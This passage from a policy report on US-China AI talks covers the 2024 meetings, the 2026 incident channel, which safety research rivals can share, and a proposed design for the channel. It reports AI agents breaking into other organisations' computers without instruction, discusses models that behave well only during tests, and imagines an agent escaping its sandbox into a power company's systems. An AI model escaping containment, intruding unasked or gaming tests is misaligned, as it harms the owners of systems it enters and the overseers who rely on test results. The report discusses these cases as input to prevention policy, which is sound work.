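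The danger is also less certain. Nobody at the 1958 talks doubted that a hydrogen bomb could destroy a city, whereas loss of control over AI is still a forecast. If one government takes the forecast seriously and the other thinks it is a trick to slow down its own AI work, they will disagree about what each would gain from restraint. But an uncontrollable AI system also threatens the country that built it, while a country's nuclear weapons mainly threaten its enemies. A government that accepts this has a selfish reason for restraint that nuclear planners did not have.

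Finally, Kennedy and Khrushchev could promise to stop nuclear tests because they controlled their countries' testing. American companies own the country's frontier AI models, so a president who promised restraint would need OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to cooperate, or Congress to pass a law compelling them to.

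## What have the United States and China settled by talking?

The United States and China began official talks about AI in 2024, and by early December 2026 they had settled little. Both had affirmed in public that a human must control any decision to use nuclear weapons. They had also agreed to hold a regular AI dialogue and to set up an incident channel. American officials have said that a meeting also produced an understanding on military AI, but the Chinese government's account of that meeting doesn't mention it.

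### Geneva and Lima

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met near San Francisco in November 2023, two weeks after their countries signed the Bletchley Declaration. They agreed that their officials should hold talks on AI. They did not pledge to keep AI out of the control of nuclear weapons, although a press report had predicted that they would.

The talks took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the American side. Yang Tao, who headed the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America, led the Chinese side. Both governments called the meeting "constructive" (Xu and Yang 2024, *Talks open window for cooperation*), but their accounts emphasised different things. The White House raised the misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese delegation complained about American restrictions on China's AI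 industry and wanted the United Nations to be the main forum for governing the technology.

The meeting produced no joint statement, shared project or rules. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* compared it to "setting up the table". *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025), from Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, called the results modest. The two governments never held a second round under Biden.

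At their last meeting, in Lima on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to both governments' summaries. Each side gave up little, since there was no public evidence that either country planned to hand that decision to a machine. But it was the first time the two leaders had jointly ruled out a use of AI, and each government put it in writing for its own officers and officials to read.

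The Lima statement is also narrow, covering only the decision to use nuclear weapons. A president could make that decision personally and still depend on AI to judge whether enemy missiles were on their way, with only minutes to question the answer. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Pentagon had promised to keep a human "in the loop" for actions critical to informing or carrying out a president's decision. Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command and communications unrealistic. It wants the two sides to look for red lines both could accept, which would be harder to write than the Lima statement but more useful.

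### From Beijing to Washington

More than a year passed before Donald Trump's administration took up the subject with China. After Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, the Chinese foreign ministry announced that the two presidents had agreed to hold a government dialogue on AI. Its spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, wanted the two countries to promote the technology's development and improve its governance, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a narrower purpose on CNBC. He wanted the talks to produce best practices that would stop "nonstate actors" from getting powerful models, Semafor reported.

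Officials next discussed AI in New York on 20 September, when Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, met Vice Premier He Lifeng and China's trade negotiator, Li Chenggang. The Americans proposed that each country notify the other of any AI incident serious enough to count as a national security event. Greer said that export controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment were not up for discussion. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives the fullest account of the meeting.

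Li told reporters that the talks had been "not bad" and confirmed that AI had come up. The Chinese summary listed AI among the subjects but did not mention the American proposal. Four days later, China's commerce ministry called the meeting the two countries' first dialogue on AI under their trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The two countries had already held talks on AI in Geneva. The agenda also included tariffs, a new trade council and an investment council.

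After Xi's visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September, the two governments announced that they would hold a regular AI dialogue and set up a channel for incidents. They also promised a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces. The visit brought no major breakthrough, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), but some analysts valued the working-level contacts, which might outlast the warmth between Trump and Xi.

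### One agreement in two texts

The two governments published separate accounts of the visit rather than a joint statement. The White House released a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), late on Friday 25 September. The Chinese account followed on Saturday in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), which lists AI seventh. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the AI passages from both.

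| Point | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Whether it exists yet | The two countries "established" it | They "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Purpose | To exchange views on "risks and benefits related to SI" | To exchange views on "risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
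| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| What counts as an incident | Not defined | Not defined |

The two passages are nearly the same, so officials had probably negotiated the wording. The obvious difference is the name of the technology. The White House also announced that both leaders had agreed to call it "super intelligence" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). But the Chinese text uses "AI" throughout, and Chinese officials have used that term since. Either Xi agreed and his government ignored the agreement, or the White House mistook his politeness for agreement.

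The different names do no harm as long as both sides know they mean the same thing. In an emergency, though, a Chinese duty officer might take a warning about an "SI incident" to mean superhuman AI. Officials could prevent this by agreeing on a glossary, without settling which name is better.

The missing definition matters more. Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. In New York the Americans had proposed a national security event as the threshold, but neither text includes it. The governments may have left it out because they could not agree, or because they lacked time to work on it in the five days between the New York talks and the end of the visit.

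The texts don't specify who will take part either. On 8 October 2026, a reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry when the new dialogue would first meet and whether senior officials would attend. The spokesperson, Mao Ning, suggested asking the Chinese department in charge, according to *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？*, an item on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻. In 2024, by contrast, the foreign ministry had itself led the delegation to Geneva.

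### Shenzhen and the exchange due in November

Bessent set out American hopes for the dialogue in a speech in New York on 10 November. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and of keeping human judgment in command, and to set up the direct channel for serious incidents. He also expected Trump's meeting with Xi in Shenzhen the following week to advance the dialogue.

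Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. Xi welcomed Trump at the airport, which he had not done for any foreign leader since taking power in 2012 (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Their meeting lasted about an hour. According to the Chinese summary, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". The summary also covers trade, drugs, online fraud and Taiwan.

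It is unclear whether officials met separately for the November exchange. EconoTimes reported on 17 November that it was still to come. Neither the Chinese summary of the Shenzhen talks nor Bessent's account on his return mentions a separate meeting. Officials may have met quietly, or the governments may have counted the presidents' conversation as the exchange. That conversation covered many subjects in an hour, which would not have been enough time to compare how the two countries test AI models.

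The Board of Trade, a joint body for tariff cuts that the United States and China set up this year, held its first meeting by video on 13 November, and China's commerce ministry announced it within a week. A first session of the AI dialogue would have been at least as newsworthy, so the lack of a similar announcement suggests that none took place. This is not proof, because either side may have had reasons to keep an early technical meeting private.

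### Humans in military decisions

On 20 November, Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed in Shenzhen that humans should be involved in military decisions. He called this one of the major achievements of Trump's trip, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The Chinese summary does not mention military decisions. It says that Xi called for human control of AI, but does not say that Trump agreed.

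Bessent also described the agreement in three ways that are not equivalent. He said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and that neither side should launch a major military operation without a human involved.

The first version would greatly change how both armed forces operate. Warships already carry guns that can detect and shoot down an incoming missile without waiting for an order, because a sailor would react too slowly. If "any" decision needed a person, navies would have to change how they use those guns. The third version would change very little, because militaries would involve people in the decision to start a war anyway, and once a person had given the order, AI systems could choose every target.

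American policy makes the broad version hard to believe. Since 2012 the Pentagon has required "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", wording it chose partly to avoid requiring human approval of every shot. This year the administration refused to assure Anthropic that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons. It is unlikely to have given China a promise it withheld from an American company. The narrow version would be consistent with both the Pentagon's policy and that refusal.

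Xi may have accepted some wording in private. He may instead have spoken only about human control in general, and Bessent may have applied that to weapons. China may also have agreed but preferred not to publish the promise. The 2024 precedent counts against treating the understanding as settled, because both governments published the sentence on nuclear weapons after Lima. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, observed that more than a week after Shenzhen, neither side had explained how the military understanding would work.

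It is also odd that the news came from a treasury secretary, because an understanding that changed how armed forces behave would have to reach them as orders from their own commanders. The memorandum on crisis communication, which the two militaries promised in September to conclude as soon as possible, would be a natural place for a definition of human involvement.

### What exists so far

The table separates what both governments have published from what only one has announced, and shows how much of it was in use by early December 2026.

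| Item | Who has announced it | State of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Human control of the decision to use nuclear weapons | Both, November 2024 | A public promise, with no way to check it |
| Regular AI dialogue | Both, September 2026 | AI discussed once, in New York, before the announcement; November exchange unconfirmed |
| Channel for AI incidents | Both, September 2026 | No public account of who staffs it or whether it has opened |
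| Memorandum on military crisis communication | Both, September 2026 | Promised; signature unconfirmed |
| Comparing tests of models before release | United States, November 2026 | An American expectation |
| Human involvement in military decisions | United States, November 2026 | Scope unclear; absent from the Chinese summary |
| Action plan for "strategic stability" | China, November 2026 | Still to be written; AI's place in it unknown |

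Trump and Xi are expected to meet for the fourth time this year at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. Reuters expects them to decide on about $30 billion in tariff cuts and on the future of the trade truce, which expires on 10 January. Neither issue concerns AI, but the leaders could easily use the meeting to name the officials in charge of the incident channel.

### Trade officials in charge

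Bessent and He are well placed to reach agreements because they can speak to their presidents directly and already meet often. The New York talks were the eighth round under the trade mechanism. Diplomats who start a new forum may spend a year arguing over its agenda and how senior the delegates should be. The two governments avoided that delay by adding AI to existing talks, and they agreed on a text within a week.

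The drawback is that a trade dispute can interrupt the AI talks. China has cut off useful contacts over unrelated disputes before. It suspended climate talks with the United States in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, and talks on nuclear arms control in July 2024 because of American arms sales to the island. If the trade truce collapses in January, He Lifeng may have no reason to meet Bessent. Officials would then need another way to continue the dialogue on AI, at a time when an incident channel would be most useful.

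Trade officials also lack the technical knowledge to compare tests of dangerous models. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) blamed the failure in Geneva partly on the make-up of the delegations and urged both countries to pair senior officials with technical experts. Bessent's department knows a good deal about banks, one likely target of AI-assisted attacks, but has much less to contribute on pathogens or loss of control.

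Finding the right experts is difficult because both governments spread the work across many agencies. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI*, each side needs institutions that can define thresholds, evaluate models and speak with enough authority to make an agreement last. Asia Society expects the process to take at least one to two years and to lead to several connected arrangements. For example, expert bodies might compare tests while security officials and diplomats supervise them.

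Neither country has separated the people who discuss shared dangers from the people who handle the trade war. The obvious American participant is CAISI, the center that tests models, but it belongs to the Commerce Department, which also runs the chip controls. A Chinese scientist who explained a testing method to the center might reasonably wonder whether the department's export officials would read the notes. China's commerce ministry reports on the AI talks and also threatens countermeasures against the chip controls.

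### Leaving out chip controls

Greer refused to discuss export controls for a practical reason. The Chinese delegation had complained about them in Geneva, and putting them on the agenda could turn talks on safety into talks on chips. MacCarthy and Schonander recommended leaving out export controls, policy on open models, and access to American models. They wanted a modest exchange, with no need for either side to bargain, on cyber threats, weapons-related misuse and unreliable systems.

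Chip export controls affect the talks even though they are off the agenda. China wants to reopen them more than it wants to discuss anything the Americans have offered. Domino Theory's *How Chip Export Controls Might Factor Into the U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue* reports that experts disagree about what to do. Sebastian Mallaby of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, would consider loosening controls in return for a safety pact. Paul Triolo, a consultant, criticised an Anthropic policy memo that called for both tighter controls and deeper engagement on safety. He argued that the memo did not explain how engagement could continue under tighter controls, and that portraying China's progress as the product of loopholes would make technical dialogue harder.

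In November, the United States tightened its controls on rented chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting. China protested, but the meeting went ahead, and Xi still called for more communication on AI safety. This is some evidence against the strongest form of Triolo's worry, that new controls would end the talks, though the presidents had other reasons to meet. It doesn't show whether Chinese officials became less forthcoming.

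Mallaby's bargain has a different weakness. China would benefit from loosened controls as soon as the chips arrived, but its safety promises would be worth little to the United States until the Americans could check them. The United States could release the chips in stages as China admitted inspectors, but no method of inspection is ready yet. Refusing to discuss chips at all, however, could obstruct any later agreement to limit the training of very large models, because counting chips would be one of the few practical ways to check compliance. Washington would also learn from the count how well its controls were working, and it is hard to see how China could agree to that while the controls remained a forbidden subject.

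Excluding open models from the discussion also leaves a gap. In May, Bessent wanted to keep powerful models away from terrorists and criminals. Two months later, the Chinese company Moonshot launched Kimi K3 and published its parameters. If American officials cannot ask their Chinese counterparts when a model is too dangerous to publish, they will barely be able to discuss the easiest way for a non-state actor to get one.

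### What each side wants and suspects

The United States wants to avoid accidents and surprises while staying ahead of China in AI. In New York, Bessent called it "very important" for the world's two leading AI powers to become less opaque to each other, but he has never presented this as a reason to slow down. After Shenzhen, he argued that an American lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were using. Trump agreed to the alert system in September but remained reluctant to add guardrails that might end that lead.

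China's stated aims are broader. Xinhua's Japanese-language report *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部* (2026) says that Guo Jiakun, speaking after the Washington summit, linked the AI dialogue to a relationship based on respect, fairness and equality, and also wanted a central role for the UN. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, insisted that dialogue must not drift toward global governance. China also values being seen to decide on AI as the equal of the United States, which the dialogue allows.

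Beijing also suspects Washington of organising other countries to exclude it. On 16 November, a reporter asked Mao Ning about an American agreement with nine countries on AI supply chains. She replied that AI belonged to all humanity and that countries should not form closed, exclusive circles, according to the Chinese news agency report *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通* (曾, 2026). The complaint is partly self-interested, because such agreements can help countries do without Chinese suppliers. But it fairly described American policy that week, when Washington was preparing to discuss shared risks with China while organising its partners and restricting access to rented chips.

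Each side has also suspected that warnings about AI's dangers are meant to help the other. In September, before the summit, Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a "sick conspiracy" meant to help China. Chinese officials and state-backed media accused Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, of "fearmongering" to help the United States after he called for slower frontier development and cooperation with China. At least one side must have been wrong about whom the warnings served. Both governments softened their tone within weeks, so their officials were either less certain than they sounded or had other reasons to want a successful summit.

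Some former American officials favour talks even if they lead to no agreement. Jeannette Chu, the senior export control official at the US embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010, argued at an event in San Francisco in July that dialogue gives the United States "visibility" into where Chinese AI is going, what has worked and what has failed. She also asked whether Americans would want to cut themselves off from understanding China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit" them (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*).

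Her argument is persuasive up to a point. An official who meets the same Chinese counterparts several times learns which agency has influence and which risks they ask about unprompted. Spies may miss this, and published Chinese research would not reveal it. But the Chinese delegation learns the same kind of thing about the American side. Chu's last remark also gives Chinese officials a good reason to say as little as possible, because she described the talks as a way to find weaknesses. Neither side would learn much if both came mainly to observe the other.

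Sceptics can point out that thirty months after Geneva, the two governments had still not published a definition of an AI incident. Some critics even think a dialogue could backfire. Semafor found that the debate did not divide neatly along party lines. Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, called scepticism about official dialogue "appropriate" but still wanted AI on the agenda in Beijing. It expected Chinese models soon to match the hacking ability of Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and to be just as dangerous if misused.

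The poor results of 2024 are weaker evidence against regular talks than they look, because officials met only once, with different kinds of people on each side, six months before an American election that put a new party in the White House. There is reason for caution about the 2026 dialogue too, since officials have so far met no more than once, unless they held the November exchange in private. But this dialogue has two advantages that the 2024 meeting in Geneva lacked. The presidents have met three times in a year, and the summer's incidents gave officials real cases to discuss.

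### What unofficial talks have added

Scientists and retired officials from the two countries discussed AI with each other well before their governments did. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, which began in Britain in October 2023, brought together Western researchers such as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell with Chinese colleagues including the Turing Award winner Andrew Yao. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, the participants agreed on a list of red lines. For example, no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval, or independently carry out a cyberattack that causes serious financial loss.

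No government adopted the list, but two years later it looks well chosen. In 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into other organisations' computers without being told to, though the known damage was far below the scientists' threshold. Companies have also handed over more of the work of building new models to AI. Officials could use the list as part of a first draft of what counts as a serious incident, since American and Chinese scientists have already agreed on it. However, the scientists signed as individuals, and a ministry may take years to approve wording that a scientist can accept quickly.

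A second series of meetings has dealt with military AI. Since 2019 the Brookings Institution in Washington and the Tsinghua centre have convened American and Chinese experts, some of them retired officers, who have worked on a shared glossary of AI terms. The confusion over "SI" shows why such a glossary is useful. The group had been meeting for five years when Biden and Xi made their statement in Lima. Nobody has published evidence that the meetings led to the statement, but by then both governments could at least consult people who had discussed AI in nuclear command with the other side.

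Unofficial talks can also continue when official ones stop. In October 2025, when the two governments had no AI dialogue, the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations (2025), an American non-profit, helped bring together American and Chinese experts to discuss the digital economy. Both delegations recognised that AI posed systemic risks no country could handle alone. Trump and Xi met in South Korea on the last day of the experts' talks, and seven months later they agreed to revive official talks.

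Chinese experts had been asking for this in public. In January 2026, Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences called in Davos for official talks to resume, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China. In February, Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, urged cooperation on catastrophic risks from AI at the Munich Security Conference. Such experts do not speak for the Chinese government, but they seldom press for a policy it has firmly rejected. Their remarks gave American officials some reason to think that spring that Beijing would accept an invitation.

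## What can rivals safely tell each other, and how would an incident channel work?

Knowledge that makes an AI system safer can also make it more capable, or show an enemy where to attack. Developers train chatbots on people's ratings of their answers, partly so that the chatbots refuse dangerous requests. The same training makes them better at following instructions, and so more useful for almost anything. To estimate how much damage an AI-assisted hacker could do to a power grid, researchers need to know where the grid is weak. A government has good reason to keep both kinds of knowledge from a rival.

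Rivals have shared safety technology before. In the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for a lock that stops anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorisation. Americans were safer if Soviet weapons had such locks, and the early versions were simple enough to explain without revealing how American weapons worked. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) cites this case and examines which parts of AI safety research rivals could share at similarly low risk.

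### Which subjects are safest

Bucknall and colleagues considered four risks of joint work. It could advance the most capable AI everywhere, including its dangerous abilities. It could help a rival catch up. It could reveal secrets outside AI, such as those about a country's cyber defences. It could also give a rival a chance to do damage, for instance by hiding a backdoor (a secret way in) in software that both sides use. The table gives their ratings of four areas of research.

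| Area | Advances AI everywhere | Helps a rival catch up | Reveals other secrets | Gives a chance to do damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Shared infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |

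Protocols are written procedures and standards, such as a common form for reporting incidents. They are the safest subject for rivals to discuss because drafting them mostly means writing down what everyone already knows. The main danger is political, because governments and companies push for standards that favour them.

Verification researchers look for ways to check claims, such as a developer's statement of how much computing power it used to train a model. Checking a claim does not improve the model, and the two sides can agree beforehand on what inspectors may see. Under the Open Skies Treaty, for example, members let one another's unarmed aircraft photograph their territory, but only with certified sensors of a fixed resolution. An inspector inside a data centre might still learn about its security systems, and a rival that helped design a checking tool could build in a way to fake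 compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such tools in the open and paying outsiders to find flaws in them.

Evaluations are riskier to share because some tests, such as those on biological weapons, contain dangerous knowledge. Testers also have to draw out a model's best performance, and developers can use the same techniques to improve their products. For example, researchers found that telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its answers on many tasks, and some developers have since built that instruction into their models. Shared infrastructure, meaning common computers or software, carries a similar risk because a cluster of chips that two governments bought for safety research could also be used to train a dangerous model.

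These ratings are the judgement of 22 researchers, none of them at a Chinese institution, and a Chinese team might worry more about inspectors. They also cover only the risks, because the paper left the benefits for others to study. Protocols look safe partly because they contain little that is new, and two governments could spend years on harmless standards that nobody needs. The areas are also broad, so the risk can vary within each one. For example, Britain's free testing software, Inspect, counts as infrastructure, but using it with Chinese testers would reveal very little.

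### Exchanging methods and keeping the questions

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent hopes to compare ways of testing models before release, which falls under evaluations, one of the riskier areas. Experts discussed how to do this at the Brookings Institution in Washington on 6 October 2026. According to *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026), a report in the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment proposed technical exchanges on evaluating loss-of-control risks and on testing models that may behave differently once they recognise a test. He also raised the problem of building sandboxes, or closed test environments, that a model cannot escape.

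Sandboxes are a good subject for rivals to discuss. After the break-ins of 2026, each government gains if the other country's agents stay where their developers put them, and a stronger sandbox doesn't make the agent inside it more capable. But an account of how an agent escaped may reveal a flaw in software that hospitals also use, so officials could wait to share it until the software's maker has fixed the flaw.

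Methods for catching a model that behaves well only during tests are harder to share safely, because a developer that knew them in detail could train a model to escape detection. Governments could discuss how often they see this behaviour and keep some of their detection methods private. They should also keep private their test questions about pathogens and their results on unreleased models.

American officials have less to lose from discussing ordinary test methods than they did a year ago. Bloomberg Intelligence estimated in early October that the top Chinese models were about 3 per cent behind American ones on benchmark scores, down from about 15 per cent earlier in the year. But benchmarks are a poor guide to the stronger models that companies keep for internal use.

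Kyle Chan of Brookings suggested beginning with "selective sharing" about incidents, including facts already in public, before negotiating what each side must disclose. Officials on each side could fill in a draft incident form for the Medicare breach in Australia, using the published documents. By comparing the two forms, they would learn where their definitions differ without revealing any secrets.

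At the same event, James Andrew Lewis, who has taken part in negotiations with China, rejected arms control as a framework for now. He thought the two sides saw the risks too differently and lacked the necessary data. *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) likewise treats the planned incident channel as a confidence-building measure. The channel would not limit either country's AI and has no provisions for enforcement or verification. That makes it easier to agree on, but officials still have to design it.

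### What counts as an incident

According to EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche warned that Washington and Beijing have not agreed on a threshold for notifying each other or on how to respond. Without a threshold, a government whose developer has lost track of an agent may decide that the matter is too small to mention. The government that receives a warning may mistake it for a threat if the two sides have no agreed response.

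LaRoche cited crisis contacts between Washington and Moscow during the Cold War as an example. The two governments set up their hotline well before they agreed on the criteria for using it. In the 1963 hotline memorandum, they said only that it was for emergencies. In 1971 they agreed to notify each other at once of any accidental or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation. LaRoche is right that the criteria are missing, but officials can open the line before they finish them.

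In *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, written soon after President Trump's visit to Beijing in May, Karson and Koh of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, offer a draft definition of an incident. They define it as a single event in which an AI system fails, falls into the wrong hands or behaves unexpectedly, and so endangers lives or property enough to need an urgent, large-scale response. They exclude slow problems, such as a gradual decline in a model's performance.

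The AI break-ins disclosed in 2026 would probably not have met this test, because the known damage was slight. Excluding them is reasonable for a line reserved for emergencies, but a warning is most useful before damage is done, for example when an agent is already inside a power company's computers. A better rule would also cover any AI agent that enters another country's power, water, health, financial or military systems without permission. Smaller cases could go into a routine weekly message. Karson and Koh already want regular non-emergency exchanges to keep the channel working.

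The two governments may disagree about what to protect from AI. Lonergan notes that China also considers AI's security risks in terms of protecting the party's rule. If the definition of an incident included threats to public order, Beijing could use the channel to complain about what an American chatbot writes about Chinese leaders.

The channel Bessent has described would carry notices about each country's own models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026). Such notices might not help a victim that finds an unknown agent before its developer notices it is missing, as Hugging Face did in July. They would also leave out models from other countries. Lawfare, an American website on law and security, imagined an AI system from a third country that starts to accumulate resources on stock markets and tries to get into critical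 infrastructure. The channel should therefore carry both questions and warnings about models from any country.

Karson and Koh would handle clearly adversarial incidents outside the incident channel once officials have attributed them to a state. The limit to clear cases matters because nobody may know in the first few hours whether a state was involved, and a channel that excluded every suspected attack would be unavailable when the two sides most needed it.

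### Who decides, sends and receives

A written rule should let a duty officer send a warning without a minister's approval, because ministers often have reasons to wait, such as a summit the following week. The rule could require a message within one hour of a credible report of an incident, even if nobody yet knows the cause.

Karson and Koh suggest the State Department for the American end, with technical support from the center that tests AI models. The State Department already runs the American side of the Nuclear Risk Reduction Center, a round-the-clock message link with Moscow set up under a 1987 agreement. For the Chinese end, they suggest the foreign ministry and the Cyberspace Administration, which regulates AI services. Each pair combines diplomats with people who can understand a technical report.

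Karson and Koh prefer civilian bodies because political disputes are especially likely to disrupt military contacts. They also found existing lines too slow and too political. The link between the two defence ministries requires 48 hours' notice before a call. Calls on the Beijing-Washington hotline went unanswered after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and after a Chinese fighter and an American spy plane collided near Hainan in 2001.

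According to Lawfare, an AI hotline could still build on existing crisis lines, which would save money and require less negotiation. In some cases, a military line is the only sensible choice. If an American drone malfunctioned in the South China Sea, China's armed forces would need to hear from the American military, not from a civilian office that had to ask the Pentagon what had happened.

A civilian desk would not cost much. A week has 168 hours, so staffing one position around the clock takes about five people working 35 hours each. A duty officer and a technician on every shift would take about ten people in each country, not counting cover for holidays and illness.

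### What a message contains

The first message should be short enough to write before anyone understands the incident. It would give the time, what the AI system is doing and where, the developer and model if known, and whether anyone has stopped it. The sender would also suggest what the receiver can do immediately, state how certain each point is, and promise a time for the next message. The message would leave out blame, details of how the model works, and the exact flaw the system used.

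A fixed form helps with translation, since a duty officer in Beijing can tell what field 4 covers before anyone has translated its contents. In *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks with a Bilateral Communication Channel?*, Al-Sayed (2026) sees another advantage in the Nuclear Risk Reduction Center's short formatted messages, because agreeing on a form makes governments think about technical and organisational problems in advance. Karson and Koh would borrow from existing work such as the OECD's common framework for reporting AI incidents.

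The receiver also has to know that the message is genuine. AI can now imitate a familiar voice on the telephone, so the desks could use digital signatures instead. The sender's computer uses a secret key to calculate a code from the message, and the receiver checks the code with a matching public key that the two sides exchanged in person. If anybody changes a word, the check fails. A valid signature shows which desk sent the message, but not that the message is true. The equipment should also be separate from ordinary government networks, because the agent in question may already be inside them.

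### What the receiver does, and how a case ends

The receiving desk would acknowledge the message within minutes, warn the owners of threatened systems and search for traces of the agent. It would then reply with what it found. Neither government is likely to promise not to retaliate, but each could promise to use the channel before it acts against computers in the other country.

The two desks could close a case once the developer had stopped the agent, the victim had confirmed its removal, and the desks had exchanged short accounts of the cause. If the accounts differed, the desks could record both and close the technical part of the case.

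Officials would still need somewhere to discuss what they had learned. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, another proposal from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Godek and Elmgren recommend a standing dialogue that draws on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, a 1998 agreement under which American and Chinese officers meet to discuss safety at sea. They conclude that such talks last when meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides see some value in them. But China suspended the maritime meetings in August 2022 and they resumed only in April 2024, so the incident desks should be able to keep working if the AI dialogue stops.

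By early December 2026, the two governments had publicly agreed to have a channel but had not announced agreement on any of these steps, from defining an incident to closing a case. Officials may have agreed on some of them in private.

### An invented case

In this invented case, an American developer is testing whether its AI agent can break into a simulated power company. A mistake in the firewall settings lets the agent reach the internet, where it finds a real power company in a Chinese province and enters five of its computers. One of these computers can send commands to substations. The agent sends none but copies a map of the control system. At 2 a.m. in China, which is 1 p.m. the previous day in Washington, an engineer notices an unfamiliar program on two of the five computers.

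| Hours after discovery | Without a channel | With a channel |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The power company disconnects the two computers and reports the intrusion. The program has been communicating with rented servers in the United States. | The same |
| 3 | Security officials note that the intruder copied a map of the controls and left the power on, as a state preparing for later sabotage might. | Officials have the same suspicion, but the Chinese desk sends a question with the times, the server addresses and a digital fingerprint of the program. |
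| 4 | The foreign ministry contacts the American embassy, where nobody knows anything about it. | The American desk acknowledges the question and calls the owner of the servers, who identifies the customer. |
| 7 | The agent, still running on the other three computers, copies more files. Officials conclude that the attackers are pressing on. | The developer matches the fingerprint to its test, stops the agent and saves the records. |
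| 9 | A Chinese military unit breaks into the American servers to find out who is responsible. | The American desk explains the test, gives the time it ended and lists all five computers. |
| 12 | The owner of the servers detects the break-in and reports a Chinese attack to Washington. | The power company finds the program on the three computers it had missed. |
| 24 | Each government believes that the other attacked first. | Chinese officials still want to see the test records, but they have not entered any American servers. |

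The events in the left-hand column could go differently, because embassies do pass on urgent questions and governments usually respond to an intrusion by investigating it. But the whole case lasts only half as long as it takes to arrange a call on the defence ministries' link.

The right-hand column depends on some luck, because the owner of the servers has to identify its customer within hours and the developer has to have kept good records. After Hugging Face announced its break-in, OpenAI needed four days to trace the agent to its own models. With a similar delay here, the American desk could only have reported at hour 9 that it was still looking, and Chinese officials would have had to decide whether to wait.

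Some incidents would allow much less time. A group of American and Chinese security experts warned in September that if an AI system interfered with a nuclear command network, either government might have only minutes to decide whether the other had attacked, according to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026). Al-Sayed writes that American policy may allow a nuclear response to some non-nuclear attacks with very severe effects.

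The Jerusalem Post's *Autonomous AI threats leave US and China minutes to prevent nuclear crisis* reports that experts' proposals include a hotline, a red line around nuclear systems, and human control over consequential cyberattacks. No incident desk could trace an AI agent in minutes, so for nuclear command networks, the rules agreed in advance would matter more than the hotline.

### How the channel could fail

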